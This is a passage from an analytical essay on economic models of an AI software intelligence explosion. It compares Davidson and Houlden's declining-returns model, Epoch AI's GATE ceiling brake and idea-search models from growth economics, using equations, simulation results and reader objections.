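| 2.5 | 2 | 4.0 | 6.6 | 2.8 |
| 2.5 | 1 | 6.6 | 9.8 | 5.9 |
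| 2.5 | ½ | 9.2 | 11 | 15 |
| 2.5 | hard wall | 11 | 11 | 95 |

With r0 = 1.2 and the ceiling fixed, changing q from 2 to ½ multiplies the distance to the peak by 3.5. Both curves bend fairly gently, and Davidson and Houlden's two warnings are also consistent with sharper bends. With q = 5, the peak comes after only 0.4 OOMs. With q = 0.05, which keeps r within about 11% of its starting value until one OOM from the ceiling, it comes after 10.7 OOMs. An error in the shape changes the distance to the peak proportionally less at the higher starting value, because r has further to fall before it crosses 1.

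In the entry for r0 = 2.5 and q = ½, software is still improving 4.6 times as fast as at the start when it reaches the ceiling and abruptly stops improving. Progress can therefore end suddenly even in a model where r falls smoothly to zero. For every q below 1, r stays high for so long that its final drop comes too late to bring the pace to zero. The straight line, q = 1, is the lowest value for which improvement always slows to a halt before software reaches the ceiling.

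The value of r never rises on any of these curves. Davidson and Houlden say they don't model the possibility that superhuman AI finds a radically new way to make progress, which could raise returns partway along the path.

The table also holds r0 fixed while the shape changes, which understates how much depends on the shape, because Davidson and Houlden used the straight line to calculate r0. Before their last adjustment, which accounted for the progress software would make before ASARA arrives, r was 1.7. They assumed software was about 10 OOMs from its limits, so they lowered r by 0.17 for each OOM, and three OOMs of progress by 2030 reduced it to 1.2.

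These figures do not quite fit together. If ASARA is 11 OOMs from the limits and software has to advance three OOMs to reach ASARA, then software starts 14 OOMs from the limits. The paper uses that distance in a variant that begins before ASARA. A straight-line decline from 1.7 over 14 OOMs gives 1.34 at ASARA, and the peak then comes 2.8 OOMs after ASARA instead of 1.8.

The shape of the decline matters more than this. With the paper's figures of a starting r of 1.7, 10 OOMs and three OOMs of earlier progress, a curve with q = 2 gives an r of 0.83 at ASARA, so the loop slows down from the start. With q = ½, r is 1.42 at ASARA, and if the same curve then applies to the remaining 11 OOMs, acceleration lasts for 5.6 of them.

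## What Davidson and Houlden's simulations found

Nobody knows the exact values of the inputs to the four lines of code, so Davidson and Houlden ran a Monte Carlo simulation, drawing the inputs from ranges they thought plausible. In 57% of the runs, better software alone produced at least three years' worth of AI progress within one year, and in 18% it produced at least ten years' worth. A year's worth means a year of progress at the recent rate, from chips and software together.

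Both percentages depend on the starting returns and the distance to the ceiling. The straight-line decline in returns affects the starting returns as well as the simulation run.

### From 1.4 to 1.2

The median starting value of 1.2 comes from a chain of adjustments to one measurement. Epoch AI studied computer vision, the branch of AI that deals with images, and estimated that training efficiency doubled 1.4 times whenever the number of researchers doubled. Davidson and Houlden call this the best data available and adjust it five times:

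| Step | Change | r afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's estimate for computer vision | | 1.4 |
| Efficient training also makes models more capable | × 2 | 2.8 |
| Fine-tuning, prompting and tools add further gains | × 1.45 | 4 |
| Chips for experiments stop growing | × 0.75 | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get ever larger hardware to invent for | × 9/16 | 1.7 |
| Returns worsen before ASARA arrives | − 0.5 | 1.2 |

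The doubling for capability is the largest upward adjustment. A developer who can train twice as efficiently can train a better model on the same chips, and a better model is worth more than extra copies of the old one. Small machine-learning experiments suggest a factor of about 1.7, and studies of human productivity suggest about 2.5. With the other adjustments unchanged, a factor of 1.7 would give an r0 of 1.0, and 2.5 would give 1.5.

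Davidson later found a reason to think the factor of 2 is too high. In the online discussion, he calculated that his inputs imply that ten times the effective training compute speeds up research fourfold. A separate calculation, based partly on a survey of AI researchers, gave a speed-up of only 2.2 times.

The cut for experiments is also a judgement. In the model's law of motion, labour has a share of 0.5 in research. If chips for experiments had historically grown as fast as research labour, freezing the chips should halve r, which would lower r0 to 0.8. Davidson and Houlden cut r by only a quarter because they think the most important experiments are about as large as the biggest training runs, and developers can't run more experiments of that size than they used to.

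The fourth adjustment is based on two measurements of progress in image recognition. Epoch AI found that efficiency doubled every nine months, while OpenAI, measuring at a fixed level of performance, found that it doubled every sixteen months. Part of the faster rate may have come from easy ideas that became available only when hardware grew, and no more ideas become available this way if hardware stays fixed.

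The last adjustment applies the straight-line decline in r to the three OOMs of progress that Davidson and Houlden expect before ASARA. Once the loop starts, the code continues the decline by subtracting from r at every doubling. The two uses cover different stretches of progress, so no decline is counted twice, but a mistake about its shape would affect both r's value at ASARA and how r falls afterwards. If r were still 1.7 when ASARA arrived, with the ceiling 11 OOMs up, acceleration would last for 4.5 OOMs instead of 1.8, and the return point would be at 7.6 OOMs instead of 3.5.

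In the simulations, r0 ranges from 0.4 to 3.6, and about 58% of the draws are above 1.

### The distance to the ceiling

The estimate of 6 to 16 OOMs has two parts, divided at the efficiency of human learning. A human brain performs something like 10^24 operations in 30 years of learning. Davidson and Houlden suppose that training ASARA takes 10^28 operations, which would make it four OOMs less efficient than a person. They widen this gap to a range of two to six OOMs.

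Davidson and Houlden then estimate how much better than a brain a learning system could be by adding up guesses for seven sources of improvement. The largest gain comes from correcting an imbalance in humans, who get very little data for the size of their brains. By the scaling rules for language models, a system as large as a brain should learn from far more than a human lifetime's experience, and correcting this imbalance might save one to five orders of magnitude of compute. Better teaching material might save up to 2.5 orders of magnitude. Other gains might come from learning rules that living tissue cannot carry out, or from AI copies sharing their internal states directly instead of talking.

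The low guesses add up to 4 orders of magnitude (OOMs) and the high ones to 14. Davidson and Houlden cut the top to 10 because 14 seemed extremely high and some of the gains may overlap. Adding the gap between ASARA and human learning raises the range from 4–10 OOMs to 6–16.

### Three units for one distance

These OOMs are OOMs of training efficiency, but the code counts doublings of research labour, and the published results are in years of AI progress. Davidson and Houlden use the following recent rates:

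| Unit | Meaning | Recent rate |
|---|---|---|
| Training efficiency | How little compute a given performance requires | Doubles every 6 months |
| Software level | How much AI research labour a fixed stock of chips supplies | Doubles every 3 months |
| Year of AI progress | About a tenfold rise in effective compute | Half from software, half from chips |

Software doubles twice as often as training efficiency because the capability adjustment counts each doubling of training efficiency as two doublings of labour. Taken literally, this means that a ceiling 11 orders of magnitude up in training efficiency is 22 orders of magnitude up in research labour.

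The distance to the ceiling affects the speed of the explosion more than its shape. If returns fall in a straight line, the pace of progress peaks at the same fraction of the way to the ceiling however far away it is, a sixth for r0 = 1.2. But if the ceiling is twice as many doublings away, the feedback builds up over twice as many doublings before the peak. At r0 = 2.5 and p = 0.3, the highest pace would then be about 35 times the starting pace instead of 5.9 times. At r0 = 1.2, it would rise only from 1.12 times to 1.25.

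The paper itself converts OOMs to doublings differently. It counts each OOM as a year of progress and each year as four doublings, which puts the ceiling between 24 and 64 doublings up. This conflicts with its finding that 18% of runs achieve ten years of AI progress. Because software supplied only half of recent progress, ten years of AI progress takes twenty years of software progress, or 80 doublings, which is above even the highest ceiling.

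At least one conversion behind the results must therefore differ from those in the text. Lukas Finnveden, a reader who tried the online version of the model, reported in the discussion that when he set the starting returns to 3.6, about 60% of runs reached ten years of progress within a year. The simulation also places 60% of ceilings more than ten years away. So a ceiling 12 years away in the simulation, for example, seems to leave room for roughly 12 years of overall progress. This would put the median ceiling at 88 doublings of research labour, twice the 44 that the text implies. The results are probably safer to use in years than converted into software doublings.

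### Three years in one, or ten

Each run independently draws four numbers: r0, the distance to the ceiling, p (between 0.15 and 0.6), and the initial speed-up, which is how much faster software improves once ASARA is at work. The distance to the ceiling is spread evenly between 6 and 16, and the other three inputs are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. Chips stay fixed throughout.

The initial speed-up ranges from 2 to 32, with a median of 8. Davidson and Houlden define ASARA as AI that can replace each human researcher with 30 equally able copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. In their equation, having 30 times as many researchers makes progress 2.8 times as fast, and having them think 30 times as fast makes it 5.5 times as fast. Thinking speed has the larger effect because it doesn't cause researchers to duplicate each other's work. Together, the two changes make progress about 15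 times as fast. Estimates based on surveys of AI researchers range from 10 to 28. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median partly because weaker AI systems will already have made some of the easy improvements.

The results were:

| AI progress | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years' worth | 18% | 12% |

Three years is about the time between GPT-2 and the first version of ChatGPT. Davidson and Houlden say readers should take at most one significant figure in these results seriously. They put more weight on the looser conclusion that AI progress, averaged over a year, could easily be more than three times as fast as it has been and might be ten times as fast, but won't be thirty times as fast without a radically new approach to AI.

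The ceiling has little effect on the three-year result. If r stayed at 1, three years' progress would require an initial speed-up of six, because software would also have to supply the progress that normally comes from chips. In 60% of the draws, the initial speed-up is above six. Finnveden estimated that the falling r lowers the chance of three years' progress by only 5–10%.

The ten-year result is much more sensitive. Finnveden changed how the model treats the ceiling and left the other inputs alone:

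| Treatment of the ceiling | Chance of ten years' progress within one year |
|---|---|
| No ceiling | About 60% |
| r constant until software hits the ceiling | 33% |
| r falls in a straight line | 18% |

The first drop in probability reflects the chance that ten years of progress is not possible. The second comes entirely from the shape of the decline in returns, which nearly halves the probability even though the ceilings are the same. A curve that fell early would lower it further, so the 18% depends on the assumption that returns decline in a straight line.

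### Time to retrain

In the retraining variant, Davidson and Houlden assume that training time must halve whenever the pace of progress doubles, and that developers use up one doubling of software to achieve each halving. If the pace would otherwise double after every five doublings of software, it doubles after every six in this variant.

Including retraining makes almost no difference. The chance of three years' progress within a year is 57% with retraining and 56% without, and the chance of ten years' progress is 19% with it and 17% without. Retraining is an extra burden, but this variant also softens slowdowns because developers can let training runs grow longer again. That may explain the slightly higher chances. The differences may also be random variation, because the same basic model gave 57% and 18% in the main results but 56% and 17% in this comparison.

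### Progress before full automation

The main simulations start on the day ASARA arrives, as if AI had not helped with research before. In practice, weaker systems will have been speeding up research for some time, leaving fewer improvements for ASARA to find.

In the model, r depends on how advanced the software is, regardless of whether people or AI systems made the earlier improvements. Each OOM gained before ASARA therefore limits the later explosion in two ways, by bringing the ceiling one OOM closer and by lowering r by another 0.17. Starting from 1.7, r drops below 1 after 4.1 OOMs. If reaching ASARA took five OOMs of software progress instead of three, the loop would begin with an r of 0.85 and slow down from the start.

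Suppose AI takes over 26% of a company's research, the share Chan and colleagues cite for Anthropic in August 2026, and the staff spend all their time on the other 74%. Research labour then rises by a factor of 1.35, and with p = 0.3 software improves about 9% faster. This rough estimate of the value of partial automation leaves out AI's help with work that people still lead, so the true figure may be a good deal higher.

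Faster software progress before ASARA might only make ASARA arrive sooner, without increasing the amount of software progress needed to reach it. But chips take years to build, so if AI speeds up software more than it speeds up chip production, software will supply a larger share of the effective compute that ASARA requires. The loop would then start closer to the ceiling.

Davidson and Houlden explore this stage in a "gradual boost" variant, which begins with AI making software progress 10% faster. Over five years, the boost grows to the size that the main model applies all at once. Because the variant simulates the progress before ASARA, it drops the adjustment that lowered r from 1.7 to 1.2 and starts three orders of magnitude further from the ceiling.

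| | Main model | Gradual boost |
|---|---|---|
| Starting returns, median | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| Starting returns, range | 0.4 to 3.6 | 0.57 to 5.1 |
| Distance to the ceiling | 6 to 16 | 9 to 19 |
| Three years' progress within one year | 56% | 59% |
| Ten years' progress within one year | 17% | 32% |
| Ten years' progress within four months | 12% | 24% |

The chance of ten years' progress nearly doubles because the variant starts with higher returns, even though early progress still uses them up. When a reader asked about the apparent contradiction, Davidson answered in the discussion that the higher inputs outweighed the change to the model, and that with the same inputs the variant gives a slower takeoff than the main model.

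The higher inputs may not be the whole explanation. In the median case, r has fallen to 1.34 by the time ASARA arrives and the ceiling is 11 orders of magnitude away, so conditions are only a little better than in the main model. About 63% of the draws would still have an r above 1 at that point, compared with 58% in the main model.

Another likely cause is that the variant's equations apply the full feedback rule from the first day. Each software gain speeds up research as though AI were already doing all of it, and the growing boost comes on top of that. At the median values, this early feedback doubles the pace by the time software has gained three OOMs. The loop therefore reaches ASARA at a faster pace than partly automated research would produce, so the 32% looks too high.

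### Objections to the range for the ceiling

Several readers thought 6 to 16 OOMs was far too narrow a range for something so poorly understood. One commenter questioned the guess that fundamental improvements to the brain's learning algorithm might be worth a factor of 3 to 30, asking why the factor could not be 300, or 3 million, since the known laws of physics hardly constrain it.

Davidson largely accepted this. He had asked people with relevant expertise to guess at each gain. He agreed that the true uncertainty is "way bigger" than the simulation assumes, so very dramatic explosions should be given more probability. But he disagreed that the paper has no evidence on the size of an explosion. He argued that ten orders of magnitude would be a very large gain by the standards of most technologies, and that the gap between ASARA and human learning can at least be roughly estimated.

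Finnveden argued more specifically for a higher top end. He pointed out that the paper's high guesses add up to 14 OOMs, not the 12 it originally gave. He also doubted that 14 was extreme for the limits of what any technology could achieve, because transistor costs fell by about eight OOMs between 1969 and 2005. Davidson replied that transistors had started from a much worse position than anything evolution produced. He estimated that the brain's energy use is only about six OOMs from a basic physical limit on computation.

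Finnveden also questioned the historical evidence against a high ceiling. Davidson and Houlden had noted that Epoch AI found no gains in training efficiency much above two OOMs, which makes a ceiling of 16 OOMs look doubtful. But Epoch AI measured how far researchers had cut the compute needed for a fixed performance, and such savings soon run out, since no one can train a capable model on almost no compute. The ceiling concerns how much better a model can get on a fixed amount of compute, where there may be much more room for improvement. Davidson said he had not appreciated this and agreed that it weakens the case against a high ceiling.

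Adding all the high guesses together, however, assumes that every source of improvement turns out as large as it plausibly could, which is unlikely if the sources are independent. The method therefore gives a wider range than the individual guesses justify. But the range could still be too low if the guesses themselves are too low.

Davidson reran the model after raising the top of the range for gains beyond the human brain from 10 orders of magnitude to 16. The chance of three years' progress within a year hardly changed. The chance of ten years' progress rose by about ten percentage points, and the chance of fifteen years' progress within four months rose from about zero to about 10%.

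The rerun probably understates the effect, because it changed only the ceiling. A more distant ceiling would also raise r0, since Davidson and Houlden used the distance to work out how far returns would fall before ASARA. If today's software were 20 OOMs from its limits instead of 10, r would fall by 0.085 per OOM and would still be about 1.45 after three OOMs. Acceleration would then last for 5.2 of the remaining 17 OOMs, compared with 2.8 if r0 stayed at 1.2.

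## The GATE model's brake on the growth rate

A model can also leave r unchanged and slow software progress with a separate factor. Epoch AI did this in *GATE* (2025), the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, which covers the whole economy and not just AI research. In GATE, investment buys chips and pays for research on hardware and software. Together these determine the world's effective compute, which determines the share of work tasks that AI can do. Automation raises economic output, and part of the extra output is reinvested in AI. A hypothetical planner chooses investments to maximize the value of consumption over time.

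GATE's equation for software belongs to the same family as Davidson and Houlden's:

underlying growth rate of S = constant × S^(−φ) × (research spending)^λ

The exponent φ (phi) takes the place of β and makes ideas harder to find as software improves. By default, φ is 0.32 and λ is 0.14.

The GATE paper calls the lack of a ceiling in this equation a "major shortcoming". Hardware faces physical limits, such as the minimum energy a computation needs. Many standard algorithms already match a theoretical lower bound on how their running time grows with problem size, so the paper concludes that software as a whole very probably has a limit too.

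### The equation

GATE multiplies the underlying growth rate by a number between 0 and 1, which works as a brake:

growth rate of S = underlying growth rate × brake

brake = (log of the ceiling − log of S) / (log of the ceiling − log of the starting S)

The brake is the fraction of the distance to the ceiling, measured in OOMs, that software still has to cover, or 1 − x in the notation used for the straight line. It equals 1 at the start, 0.5 halfway, and 0 at the ceiling. GATE applies the same brake to hardware, whose default ceiling is five OOMs above today's computation per dollar.

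GATE keeps φ at 0.32 at every software level, whereas in the straight-line model research itself gets harder at an increasing rate. If spending stays the same, each doubling of software in GATE therefore lowers underlying growth by the same 20%. The brake slows growth further, and its strength depends only on how much of the distance to the efficiency limit is left.

### A ceiling of four or five OOMs

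The paper gives two default values for GATE's ceiling on software efficiency: 10,000 times the early 2025 level in the parameter table, and 100,000 times in the explanation below it. The range runs from 50 times to 100 million times that level. These figures refer to training efficiency within "the current paradigm of deep learning", so a new approach to AI might have a higher ceiling.

The paper calls the value highly speculative and offers three rough arguments for it:

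| Argument | Room for improvement |
|---|---|
| Smallest computation that could learn to classify the ImageNet pictures, against what a leading model used | About 10 OOMs |
| Computation in 30 years of human learning, against an estimate for training human-level AI | About 12 OOMs |
| Progress of about 4 OOMs since 2014, which seems likely to continue for as long again | 4 OOMs |

The first two results are above the top of GATE's range, and the default is close to the third. The ImageNet calculation also seems to contain an error. It relies on a theorem by Bubeck and Sellke about how many parameters a model needs to fit a given number of data points smoothly. The paper uses 1,000, the number of picture categories, as the number of data points, but the standard training set has about 1.3 million pictures. With 1.3 million, the same arithmetic leaves room for only about 4 OOMs.

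### Steady underlying growth

The brake is easiest to follow when underlying growth is steady. Write g for the underlying growth rate and L for the distance to the ceiling at the start, in natural-log units. Software then closes the remaining distance at a rate proportional to that distance, which gives

remaining distance after t years = L × exp(−g × t / L)

The remaining distance therefore halves at regular intervals of 0.69 × L/g years.

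GATE starts software growth at 70% a year, compounded continuously, which is almost exactly one doubling a year. With a ceiling of 10,000, L is 9.2 and the remaining distance to the ceiling, measured in OOMs, halves every 9.1 years. Software gains two OOMs in the first 9.1 years, one in the next 9.1, and half an OOM in the 9.1 after that.

| Years after the start | Software level with the brake | Growth rate | Software level without it |
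|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 70% | 1 |
| 5 | 18 | 48% | 33 |
| 10 | 135 | 33% | 1,100 |
| 20 | 1,330 | 15% | Past the ceiling |
| 30 | 3,900 | 7% | Past the ceiling |

Software would pass the ceiling after 13 years without the brake, but with it, software approaches the ceiling and never reaches it. The higher default of 100,000 changes the first decade only modestly, giving a software level of 190 after ten years. If the ceiling were 11 orders of magnitude away, the remaining distance would halve every 25 years.

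Steady underlying growth is an illustration, not a forecast. At GATE's default exponents, research spending would have to grow about fivefold in the first year to offset the rising difficulty.

### The brake in a fully automated loop

GATE has no direct loop from AI researchers to better software, because its research input is money. Better software has to automate more of the economy and raise output before the planner has more to spend on research. The paper says that using money as the input avoids tracking human and AI labour separately, and that a lower λ can represent human bottlenecks. It gets its λ of 0.14 by multiplying 0.4, an estimate for research labour on the chess program Stockfish, by 0.35, because extra money adds less than proportionally to labour. With these exponents, even if spending doubled every time software did, underlying growth would fall by 12% per doubling.

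To compare the brake with the other ceilings, the calculations below take it out of GATE and put it on the automated loop, with p = 0.3 and constant underlying returns of r0. The pace then follows

pace / starting pace = S^ε × (1 − x)

where ε is p(1 − 1/r0), as in the model without a ceiling.

Each doubling of software now changes the pace in two ways. The feedback raises it by a fixed percentage, which is 3.5% at r0 = 1.2 and 13% at r0 = 2.5. The brake lowers it by the fraction of the remaining doublings that this one uses up, which is 2.8% (one thirty-sixth) when 36 are left and 10% when ten are left.

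Acceleration ends when the two effects cancel out. In natural-log units, this happens at

distance left at the peak = 1/ε

At r0 = 1.2, 1/ε is 20 natural-log units, or 8.7 OOMs. At r0 = 2.5, it is 5.6 units, or 2.4 OOMs. The formula does not include the ceiling's position, so **moving the ceiling does not change how far below it the peak falls**. If the ceiling is one OOM further away, acceleration lasts one OOM longer.

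| Distance to the ceiling (OOMs) | Peak at r0 = 1.2 (OOMs) | Highest pace relative to the start | Peak at r0 = 2.5 (OOMs) | Highest pace relative to the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | No acceleration | 1 | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| 11 | 2.3 | 1.03 | 8.6 | 7.7 |
| 16 | 7.3 | 1.26 | 13.6 | 42 |

At r0 = 1.2, raising the ceiling from 11 to 16 OOMs more than triples the distance to the peak, whereas with the straight line the same change added less than one OOM to that distance. A forecaster who uses the brake therefore needs a much more accurate estimate of the ceiling, at least if returns are close to 1.

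The table also shows that an r0 above 1 no longer guarantees any acceleration. At r0 = 1.2, the loop slows down from the first day if the ceiling is less than 8.7 OOMs away, as it is under both of GATE's default values. At r0 = 2.5, the loop accelerates for 1.6 or 2.6 OOMs under those defaults.

The parallel-labour exponent p affects where the peak falls here, although it did not in the straight-line case. A larger p strengthens the feedback in each doubling but does not change the brake. With the ceiling at 11 OOMs and r0 = 1.2, raising p from 0.3 to 0.6 moves the peak from 2.3 OOMs to 6.7, and lowering it to 0.15 removes the acceleration altogether. At r0 = 2.5, the peak comes at 9.8 OOMs with p = 0.6 and at 6.2 with p = 0.15.

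The return point comes from the epidemic equation again, with ε × L in place of r0:

x = 1 − exp(−ε × L × x)

For the common values, ε × L is 1.27 and 4.56, which puts the return points at 4.3 and 10.9 OOMs. Software also approaches the ceiling much faster than with the straight line, because the feedback keeps raising underlying growth and the brake removes only a share of it. If the first doubling takes 30 days and r0 is 1.2, a doubling at the pace software has at 10 OOMs takes about three and a half months, compared with more than three centuries with the straight line.

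### The returns an observer would measure

Although r0 stays constant in the equation, someone who watched only the software and the research would see returns fall. The returns implied by the pace are

1 / implied r = 1/r0 + 1/(p × remaining distance)

with the remaining distance in natural-log units. They reach zero at the ceiling, as they must, but they are already below r0 on the first day. With the ceiling 11 OOMs away, an underlying r0 of 1.2 behaves like 1.04 at the start, and 2.5 behaves like 1.9.

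If software was already slowing down because of its ceiling, an r0 estimated from historical data without the brake already includes some of that slowdown, and adding the brake counts it twice. For the loop to start with implied returns of 1.2, the underlying r0 must be 1.43, which puts the peak at 6.1 OOMs instead of 2.3. For implied returns of 2.5, the underlying r0 is 3.7 and the peak moves from 8.6 OOMs to 9.0. At the lower value, the choice between the two readings of r0 changes the length of the acceleration by nearly four OOMs, more than most changes to the shape of the ceiling do.

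### Moving the start date

The brake equals 1 at the start because its formula divides by the distance at the start. GATE starts in 2025, but a modeller could use the same equation with any start date.

Suppose the ceiling is 4 OOMs above the software of 2025, and software improved by 4 OOMs over the previous decade. A version of the model that starts in 2015 has 8 OOMs to cover, so by 2025 its brake, which multiplies underlying growth, has fallen to a half. To match the 70% growth in 2025 of a version that starts that year, its underlying growth must be 140%. The two versions make identical predictions from 2025 on, because the doubled underlying growth and the halved multiplier cancel out. But if the modeller moves the start date to 2015 and leaves underlying growth at 70%, the model gives only 35% growth in 2025.

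The earlier start also implies that if software grew at a steady rate from 2015 to 2025, as the paper's third argument for the ceiling assumes, the underlying growth rate must have doubled over that decade to offset the brake. Rising research effort might have caused this, but a model that starts in 2025 does not have to account for it.

In the automated loop, the date when the brake is set to 1 affects how fast software improves, but not the software level at which growth peaks. If the ceiling is 14 OOMs above today's software and ASARA arrives after three of them, a brake set to 1 today has fallen to 0.79 when ASARA arrives. Resetting it to 1 on that day, without adjusting the constant, makes software improve 27% faster at every later level. With either start date, growth at r0 = 1.2 still peaks 8.7 OOMs below the ceiling, which is 2.3 OOMs after ASARA.

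### The ceiling in Davidson's 2023 model

Before his work with Houlden, Davidson built a larger model for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, which he presented in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023). Epoch AI explains in *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* that it wrote the code and ran the simulations. Davidson's "full takeoff model" has separate equations for the production of goods and services, hardware research and software research. Labour, capital and effective compute are inputs to all three, according to *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*.

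Davidson's 2023 model had a software ceiling. According to a footnote in his summary, the returns to hardware and software research get worse as each approaches its ceiling. Well below the ceiling, each doubling of cumulative spending on software research produces about 1.25 doublings of software. The footnote doesn't give the shape of the decline, but as Davidson describes it, the ceiling lowered returns, which makes it closer to his later straight-line decline than to GATE's brake on the growth rate.

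The human-learning estimate in *GATE*'s list of arguments comes from the same model. Davidson's median estimate was that training AI to do all cognitive tasks with 2020 algorithms would take 10^36 operations, about 12 OOMs more than a person's first 30 years of learning. The ceiling was therefore about 12 OOMs above 2020 software, much further away than GATE's default.

The ceiling probably had little effect on the 2023 model's main result, a median of about three years between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them. Davidson's best guess was that this stretch takes 4 OOMs of effective compute, part of which comes from better chips and higher spending. His list of the seven inputs that matter most for takeoff speed ranks the returns to software research fourth and doesn't include the ceiling. The ceiling would matter more after AI could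 automate all cognitive tasks. Davidson put the chance of a "software-only singularity" at about 65%, but he called it temporary and expected AI's total cognitive output to grow by several OOMs before the acceleration ended.

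## Research as search through a limited stock of ideas

The straight line and GATE's brake both make progress harder as software nears its ceiling, but neither explains why. A candidate explanation from growth economics is that research is a search through possible ideas, and the better the best idea found so far, the harder it is to beat.

Kortum (1997), in *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change*, modeled research as search through a limited stock of ideas to explain why patenting and productivity growth in the United States stayed roughly constant over four decades while research employment grew sixfold. In the simplest version, from the working paper *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth* (Kortum, 1994), each new idea is a random draw from a fixed distribution of possible techniques and matters only if it beats the best technique so far.

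### Rarer improvements and smaller ones

For draws from any continuous distribution, the chance that the latest of K draws is the best so far is 1/K, because each draw is equally likely to be the best. Kortum shows that K draws produce about ln K + 0.58 improvements on average, so the first million draws produce about 14 improvements and the second million add only 0.7.

Every doubling of research therefore brings the same number of improvements. Whether it also brings the same gain in software depends on how large they are, so **returns fall when improvements get smaller**. In the notation of the takeoff models:

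r = p × average size of an improvement, in natural-log units

The p appears because K measures research after adjusting for duplication. If research labour doubles at regular intervals, K doubles only p times in each interval.

With r at 1.2 and p at 0.3, the average improvement is 4 natural-log units, or a factor of 55. A single idea in AI rarely gives that large an improvement, but software has many parts, each with its own search. If software had a hundred parts whose gains multiplied, an average improvement of 4% would give the same r.

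### A power-law tail

Kortum proves that the average percentage improvement stays the same at every level of technology only if ideas follow a Pareto (power-law) distribution. The chance that a new idea beats software level S is then proportional to S^(−β), where β is the same parameter that represents ideas getting harder to find in the law of motion. At β = 0.25, each doubling of S makes a new idea 16% less likely to be an improvement, the same slowdown as in the law of motion.

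The average improvement is 1/β, so r is constant at p/β. Models with constant returns therefore assume, in effect, that ideas follow a power law with no upper limit. However good software gets, there is an idea twice as good, and it is always harder to find by the same percentage.

Jones (2022), in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, finds it "slightly uncomfortable" to have to assume that the ideas that exist follow a power law. Economists usually try to explain power laws in incomes or city sizes as the result of some process, rather than assume them.

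### A tail with a top

Jones proves a general rule for the best of K draws. As K grows, K times the chance that the next draw beats the current best converges to a random variable with an average of 1. The rule also covers distributions with a maximum, such as the uniform distribution, which Jones mentions as an example. A ceiling on software would be such a maximum. The formulas below follow from the rule.

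Write u for the logarithm of the ratio between the ceiling and the current software level. Suppose that near the ceiling the chance of a better idea shrinks as u^c, where c is a constant (1 for the uniform distribution). K times this chance stays roughly constant, so

u = constant × K^(−1/c)

The remaining distance is a power law in cumulative research. If c is 1, doubling all the research ever done halves the distance. The average improvement is u/c, which gives

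r = p × u / c

As software approaches its ceiling, r therefore falls to zero in a straight line, as Davidson and Houlden assumed.

If the ceiling is 11 OOMs above the starting level, r starts at 1.2 when c is 6.3 and at 2.5 when c is 3.0. Halfway to the ceiling, successful ideas are 80 times rarer than at the start in the first case and 8 times rarer in the second. In both cases, they are also half as large on average.

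However, the straight line may describe only the last part of the approach to the ceiling. If ideas follow a power law all the way to the ceiling, with none above it, an r that starts at 1.2 is still at 90% of its starting value when four OOMs are left, and at 44% when one is left. This resembles Davidson and Houlden's alternative guess, in which returns fall little until software is close to its limits.

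A hard wall, with constant returns right up to the ceiling, requires a much odder distribution, in which many different ideas are exactly as good as the best possible one. At r0 = 2.5, about one in 21 of the ideas that beat the starting software would take it straight to the ceiling, compared with one in 560 at r0 = 1.2. The bent lines with q below 1 also require this cluster of ideas at the very top, which is a reason to doubt them.

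### A log-normal tail

Returns can also fall when software has no efficiency ceiling, for example if the values of ideas follow a log-normal distribution. In that distribution, the logarithms of the values follow a bell curve. Such distributions often arise when many independent factors multiply together.

Jones shows that the best of K log-normal draws grows roughly as exp(√(ln K)), leaving out constants. Measured in OOMs above a typical idea, the best one therefore rises with the square root of ln K. Each doubling of research adds less height than the last, and the gain is inversely proportional to the height already reached. If software starts H OOMs above a typical idea and then gains d more:

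r = r0 × H / (H + d)

Take H = 10 and r0 = 1.2, and compare this with a straight-line decline to a ceiling 11 OOMs up:

| OOMs gained | r, straight line to a ceiling | r, log-normal with no ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| 1 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| 8 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 11 | 0 | 0.57 |

Over the first OOM, r falls by the same amount in both cases. Extending this fall in a straight line would give a ceiling at 11 OOMs, which is wrong in the log-normal case, where software can improve forever. Falling returns therefore don't prove that a limit is near, but they can still end the acceleration, since r drops below 1 after about two OOMs in both cases.

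r falls much faster when the distribution of ideas has thinner tails. If the distribution is exponential, the value of the best idea grows only as ln K, and r halves each time software doubles. Starting from 1.2, r would reach 1 after a 20% improvement in software, even though this case also has no ceiling on software efficiency.

### Combining ideas

All these cases assume that a unit of research yields one draw. Jones argues that new ideas are often combinations of old ones, and that research adds ingredients to combine. If each ingredient can be in or out of a recipe, N ingredients make 2^N possible recipes. Forty ingredients make about a trillion recipes, and adding one more ingredient doubles that number.

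This changes the results. With an exponential tail, the best recipe now improves in proportion to N, so returns to new ingredients are constant. With a log-normal tail, returns rise and growth accelerates. The same distribution of ideas can therefore produce falling or rising returns, depending on how researchers use each discovery.

Jones supports the combinatorial version with data on "breakthrough" patents, which other economists identified from their text. The number of these patents grew more than twentyfold over the twentieth century. In Kortum's version, by contrast, each improvement is a constant percentage gain on average, so steady growth needs only a constant flow of them. This fits the roughly 40,000 patents granted to American inventors in each of 1915, 1950 and 1985. Jones accepts that none of these measures is perfect.

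Nobody can test a trillion recipes, but Jones argues that researchers can dismiss most bad combinations at a glance, as a cook would dismiss chicken ice cream. This seems less convincing for AI research on fixed chips, where even a promising combination may need a training run that uses a lot of compute to show whether it works. If the distribution has a maximum, combining ideas only lets software reach it with less research and cannot raise it.

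Researchers may also get better at knowing where to look for ideas. *Innovation as a search process*, a teaching note on Kortum's model, assumes that the worst idea researchers would consider gets better in step with the best technique in use. A constant number of researchers then produces improvements at a constant rate, and growth does not slow. This could not go on forever on fixed chips, because the best possible program for them does not change.

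### Ideas out of reach

The search models above treat researchers as interchangeable. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, start from the observation that AI agents find real improvements in AI software, but mostly easy ones. They compare an agent to a short robot in an orchard, which picks the low apples cheaply and cannot reach the others. Their equation is

apples left = reach × e^(−human effort − agent effort) + (1 − reach) × e^(−human effort)

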